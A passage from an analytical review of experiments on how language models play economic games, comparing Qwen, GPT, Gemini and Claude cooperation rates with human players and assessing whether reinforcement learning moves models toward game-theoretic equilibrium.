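Teo's June 2026 working draft, which proposes fixed levels of reasoning, comes closest to this design. It is by one independent researcher and covers only one model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The experiment crossed six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) with base and instruction-tuned versions, five temperatures, two degrees of compression, and neutral, cooperative and competitive wordings, for 360 combinations. In each, groups of four copies of the model played ten rounds of the public goods game above. The human results come from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, in a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter.

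Instruction-tuned models opened more cooperatively than base models, by about 4.8 of 20 tokens, and no other setting had as large an effect on the first round. I calculated this gap from Teo's regression coefficient of −0.120 per standard deviation for base models. Half the combinations used base models and half used tuned ones, so the two versions are two standard deviations apart and the coefficient is doubled. In rounds 6 to 10 the gap was about 3.2 tokens. Instruction tuning therefore moved these models away from the equilibrium of the ten-round game. Teo suggests that tuning brings out a general disposition to cooperate, which would also fit the view that post-training selects a helpful character.

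What happened after the first round looked little like human play:

| Players | Change in contribution per round | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

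The first column averages over all settings, including base models, and the other two cover tuned models under the neutral wording. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every size. Teo's draft is inconsistent about whether any combination declined. In one passage every combination rises, but in another a few combinations with 3B models and the competitive wording decline, the steepest by 0.63 tokens a round. Either way, no combination fell as fast as people did.

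In the punishment version, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from somebody else after seeing the contributions. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered the models'. Some mid-sized models punished the highest contributors most, even in the first round, when nobody had yet done anything to retaliate for. The levels of punishment are uncertain because Teo's program recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment.

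No combination matched the spread of human contributions either. Teo measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. The average distance from people was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every size, whereas two samples of 96 from the same population would seldom be more than 0.20 apart. Raising the temperature spread a model's answers more widely around one value but didn't produce the several types of player found among people. Pooling differently configured models helped more, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

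To test the imitation view, we would most need to know how far base models and tuned models each differ from people. Teo's comparison with the human data pools the two, so it can't show which plays more like people. The gap between base and tuned models may also come partly from the prompts. Teo asked a tuned model to decide how many of its tokens to contribute, but gave a base model a description of the game that broke off after "Round 1: participant P1 places". That is a sensible way to get a choice out of a base model, but the base model was then predicting what some participant did, while the tuned model was making its own choice. Giving the tuned models the unfinished description as well would separate the effect of training from that of wording.

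### Does flat play mean that a model has stopped adjusting?

Teo takes the steady contributions as evidence that a model retrieves one level of reasoning and never revises it. But in a separate test, the models reacted to co-players. Teo told tuned models how much the other three would contribute on average, from 0 to 20 tokens, and recorded their replies. For each extra token in that average, the 32B model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on temperature. The 7B model added 0.25 to 0.34 and the 1.5B model 0.12 to 0.23. People who cooperate conditionally add 0.5 to 0.7.

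What Teo calls a best response is closer to reciprocity, because the response with the highest payoff in a single round is always 0. Reciprocity can also keep contributions constant. If every player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 of what the others averaged in the last round, a group that starts at 10 stays there, because 4 + 0.6 · 10 = 10, even though everyone is reacting in every round. Without the 4 tokens, contributions fall to 6, then 3.6, and on towards zero. So people and models could respond to co-players with the same strength and differ only in what they give when the others give nothing. Putting a model in a group with three programs that contribute less every round would test Teo's claim better than letting it play copies of itself.

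The guessing game is less useful here because Teo reports the effect of tuning only for the public goods game. It does show how easily the effect of a technical setting can be mistaken for a level of reasoning. The 3B model's average guess was about 0.9, close to the equilibrium, when the model was compressed to four bits per parameter, but 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen.

The 32B model, the largest, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. The level-k formula converts that to about 0.3 steps of reasoning, too few for any smaller tuned model to count as strategic. But the usual textbook argument reaches 0 by repeatedly ruling out numbers nobody should pick, and 44.44 is the upper limit after two rounds. The model may therefore have been reciting that argument without finishing it, which the level-k formula counts as almost no reasoning.

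### When free-riding is not the equilibrium

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) report that models trained to reason free-ride more in public goods games. Teo reads both as showing that capable models reason towards equilibrium. According to *Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that cooperation was lost especially in games where players have institutions for enforcing contributions.

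In a public goods game without punishment, free-riding is the equilibrium if the game lasts one round or a fixed number of rounds. If co-players punish, it may not be. Contributing all 20 tokens costs a player 12, because 8 come back. If three co-players each spend two tokens on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18. Giving nothing is then a mistake, and a model that does so has moved away from a best response. A lower contribution rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has moved toward a best response or away from one.

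Contributing can also be in a player's own interest when the game is open-ended. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, so that a game lasts five rounds on average. Everyone contributes 20 tokens until somebody gives less, and from then on nobody contributes. A player who follows this rule earns 32 a round, or 160 in total on average. A player who gives nothing from the start earns 44 in the first round and 20 in each of the four further rounds expected on average, for a total of 124. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium, and so is contributing nothing. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If players know that round 10 is the last, cooperation unravels. Nobody has a reason to contribute in round 10, so nothing anyone does in round 9 can affect round 10, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

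Teo ran both versions. The tuned 32B model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. Base models of every size, and smaller tuned models, contributed the same amount in both games. The problem with the prompts affects this test less, since it compares each model with itself. The result suggests that tuning brought out a sensitivity to game length in a large enough model. But when told that it was in the final round, the 32B model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature but one, which matches neither equilibrium play nor the human record.

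### Twenty-five released models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that larger models can behave very differently at the end of a game. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. The models played one another, their own copies and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the co-player's last move. The table gives some of the cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma.

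| Developer | Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | two Haiku models | 39.3% and 39.8% |
| | four Sonnet and Opus models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

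Affonso attributes the differences mainly to each developer's training, and reports that the developer explains more of the variation than size, generation or reasoning ability. The Anthropic models form clusters, but the rates of the OpenAI and Google models cover almost the whole range, so knowing the developer would not have helped much in predicting how Google's next model played. Affonso compared finished models, and the developers also differ in their pretraining text, so the data cannot show that post-training caused the differences.

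The 33-fold decline Affonso reports at OpenAI, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Among Mini models alone, the drop is eightfold. The decline had largely reversed in the larger GPT-5.4.

The models played much more alike in games of coordination and competition. Affonso attributes this to the formal and logical material in every model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning would explain the similarity equally well, if different developers trained their models on similar mathematics and coding tasks.

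Affonso compares the models with people who played the prisoner's dilemma once and cooperated about 37% of the time. The models mostly played ten rounds, which gives players more reason to cooperate. The last round is a fairer comparison. People typically cooperate there 10% to 20% of the time, and none of these models fell in that range. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99% to 100% of first rounds and 56% to 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% until round 9 and then dropped to 0%. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% in every round.

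They also show why closeness to equilibrium is a poor summary. In Affonso's version, two cooperators get 3 each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Simplified versions of the three patterns would earn these totals over ten rounds:

| Strategy | Against a copy | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect (like GPT-5 Nano) | 10 | 14 |
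| Cooperate, then defect in round 10 (like Gemini 3 Pro) | 28 | 32 |
| Always cooperate (a simplified Claude Opus) | 30 | 30 |

Only the first strategy is an equilibrium when both players use it, and it earns least in both columns. The second is the best response to tit-for-tat. Affonso compares it to a model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and then exploits it by defecting at the end. This strategy can be an equilibrium if each player thinks the other might be committed to reciprocating. So a later language model that defects more than an earlier one may have moved towards equilibrium, and one that defects only in round 10 may have become better at earning points from the co-players it meets.

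The Opus models' cooperation in the last round supports neither reading. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for itself, and notes that they cite fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasons even in round 10. Affonso's design cannot rule out the possibility that the models do not apply backward reasoning to such decisions.

Affonso also cites an experiment on moral choices in which preference training amplified the biases of base models. One of these biases, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, reached 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people. Neither this experiment nor the tests by Itzhak and colleagues on OLMo and T5 included a co-player. Itzhak and colleagues traced differences in bias mainly to pretraining, which is compatible with the first result because later training can amplify a tendency that began in pretraining.

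### Training on questions with an answer key

Experiments that test a model before and after training give cleaner evidence about the effect of reward. The reward did not depend on a live co-player in the exploitability training by Nie and colleagues, or in the training Zhou and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model called Recon. Zhou and colleagues first trained Recon to copy 868 worked answers to economics questions by a larger reasoning model. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 such questions, rewarding correct answers in the required format. On 300 held-out questions, its correct answers rose from 145 to 179 after copying and to 186 after reinforcement learning.

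Zhou and colleagues then had each version play ten games against itself, 20 times per game, and counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium:

| Game | Before | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Battle of the sexes | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Wait-go | 25% | 70% | 65% |
| Duopoly | 15% | 5% | 10% |
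| Escalation | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Monopoly | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Hot-cold | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Draco | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Trigame | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| All ten | 59% | 62.5% | 68.5% |

The overall gain of 9.5 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes from wait-go and hot-cold. The 6 points that reinforcement learning added to copying are less certain, because they are less than twice their standard error.

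Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model acquired a general bias towards equilibrium that carries over to games it never saw in training. But the training questions included game theory exercises, some built from payoff tables with known equilibria, and several of the test games are textbook cases. The improvement could also come from the model getting better at reciting and applying written theory.

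The count of equilibrium outcomes also lumps together different changes in play. In the prisoner's dilemma, more equilibrium outcomes mean more defection and lower payoffs. In the stag hunt, both players cooperating and both playing safe are equilibria, so the rise to 60% could come from either. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. With the usual payoffs of 2 and 1, players who followed the mixed equilibrium would meet only 44% of the time, and the other outcomes would count as failures.

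Zhou and colleagues also measured each version's win rate against GPT-4o-mini in ten other games. The average rose from 49% to 56% over the two stages, but with ten plays per game, a rise this small could be chance. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can beat its co-player only by defecting more often. Neither of two cooperators therefore counts as winning, although they earn more than two defectors.

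*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded equilibrium play directly. It trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on payoff tables for nine classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. The reward was 1 if the model's action belonged to an equilibrium and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for a badly formatted reply. Lyu and colleagues also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the training objective preserved the model's original play.

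Other copies of the two models were trained on mathematics problems, on tic-tac-toe, or on Who's the Spy, a party game in which players describe a secret word and vote out the player whose word is different. For the two games, the reward came from playing against a fixed language model, Qwen3-14B. The table shows how often each version then chose an equilibrium action in the nine payoff tables.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
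|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 7% | 40% |
| Mathematics problems | 21% | 39% |
| Payoff tables | 44% | 64% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 32% | 57% |
| Who's the Spy | 21% | 43% |

The small model's gains partly reflect learning to answer at all. Four of the nine games have two actions, and a random choice passes in those at least half the time, so random guessing would score well above 7%. The 7B model gives better evidence. Training on payoff tables raised its score by 24 points, but it was tested on the same nine games it was trained on.

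Training on tic-tac-toe raised the 7B model's score by 17 points without any payoff tables. That comes closer to evidence of a transferable skill, and the gain came from playing against a live but unchanging co-player. Training on mathematics did not raise the 7B model's score here. It should have if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks generally improved best responses, but the run was short and raised the model's mathematics score by only about 4 points.

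A possible error makes these figures harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues multiplied some of the payoff tables by −1 to stop the models memorising them. This can change the equilibria, although they state that it doesn't. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and a lone defector gets 5. With the signs reversed, a player whose partner cooperates gets −3 for cooperating and −5 for defecting, so cooperating becomes the best choice and mutual cooperation the equilibrium. If they recalculated the answers for the reversed tables, those tables are a good test of whether a model is merely reciting. But if they kept the old answers, part of the training rewarded the wrong action.

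### Training against copies

Self-play comes closest to what the theory of learning in games describes. SPIRAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, trains a language model against itself on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a resource-trading game. MARSHAL, by Yuan and colleagues, extends the approach to more games. Both projects mainly tested whether playing games improves reasoning in other areas, such as mathematics.

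Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, went on to measure play. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games modeled on SPIRAL's three. A second model programmed each game again from its description, and they discarded any game for which the two programs behaved differently. The student model first learned to copy a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while that model played these games against itself. The student then played against copies of itself, receiving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. To keep the two sides' rewards from cancelling out, they treated one seat as the learner in each update and held the copy in the other seat fixed.

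They then tested the models on 54 variants of the games that neither had trained on, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the co-player. The table shows the share of best-of-three series each model won before and after self-play, for GameSmith and for their version of SPIRAL with the copying stage added. A model that wins 50% is level with its co-player.

| Kind of game | SPIRAL before | SPIRAL after | GameSmith before | GameSmith after |
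|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 34.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Grid | 12.8% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation | 32.7% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 48.7% |
| All | 26.7% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 42.5% |

Overall, self-play added 2.8 points to GameSmith, which could be chance over 702 series, and 6.8 points to SPIRAL, which probably isn't. The GameSmith model played better afterwards mainly because it had started out better. Li and colleagues also describe the models' ranking as inherited from the copying stage. Both models still lost more series than they won.

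Winning also depended on following the rules. A move to an occupied square or a reply over the length limit counted as a loss, and SPIRAL's model lost a quarter of its grid games this way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking fewer rules rather than from better strategy.

It is harder to tell whether self-play moved these models towards equilibrium, because a win rate depends on the co-player's mistakes. An equilibrium player at tic-tac-toe never loses, but it draws with anyone who also plays well. Exploitability would measure the distance from equilibrium directly. One hint is that the share of drawn games across SPIRAL's three games rose during training from 7–13% to 25–31%, depending on the model. Learning to defend properly at tic-tac-toe would produce such a rise, but a draw in the negotiation game can also mean that the two copies made no trades.

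The negotiation games show most clearly that a reward for winning does not count mutual gains. The winner is the player whose holdings gained more value by the end. A trade that brings one player 5 and the other 10 makes both better off, but the first player loses the game by accepting it. Training on this reward teaches a model to refuse such trades, and a model that carried the habit into an ordinary negotiation would earn less. Li and colleagues did not test the trained models on a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, so it remains unknown whether this kind of self-play also makes a model free-ride.

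None of these training experiments included human players, so they can show that reward changes how a model plays, but not that it replaced a human habit. They also don't measure how a base model plays before further training, which is the starting point that matters for the imitation view. Recon started with a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and GIFT started with instruction-tuned models. GameSmith's main model started as a base model, but its reported win rates begin after it had learned to copy its teacher.

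### Size, reasoning time and mixed data

Differences between released models are often credited to training but may come from model size. In Affonso's data, small Claude models had cooperation rates about 30 points lower than large ones, and GPT-5 Nano's rate was 47 points lower than GPT-5.4's. Teo found the opposite pattern within the Qwen family, where larger models settled on slightly lower contributions. There is no general rule for correcting comparisons between models that also differ in size.

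Reasoning models also write more before they answer, and this alone can change play. In Foster's matching game, letting Qwen3.8 reason first changed its choices sharply without any further training. A fair test of reinforcement learning would therefore run the earlier and later versions of a model both with and without written reasoning. Affonso's data cover half of this design. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, a gap well within chance given at most 616 trials per model. This result, though from one model, is some reason to look to training to explain why reasoning models cooperate less elsewhere.

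In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an equilibrium in 34.5% of games, and the reasoning model from which Recon started did so in 59%. That gap is larger than the total gain from their own training. The two models differ both in training and in how long they reason, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

The stages of training also overlap. Pretraining text can include exercises with worked solutions and text written by earlier chat models, so a base model may already have some of a tuned model's habits. Imitation is now a common way to pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning. Recon and GameSmith's student both learned first by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, the same way a model learns from human text. If such a student plays closer to equilibrium than a person would, it has still learned to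 do so by imitation, in this case of a model trained by reward.
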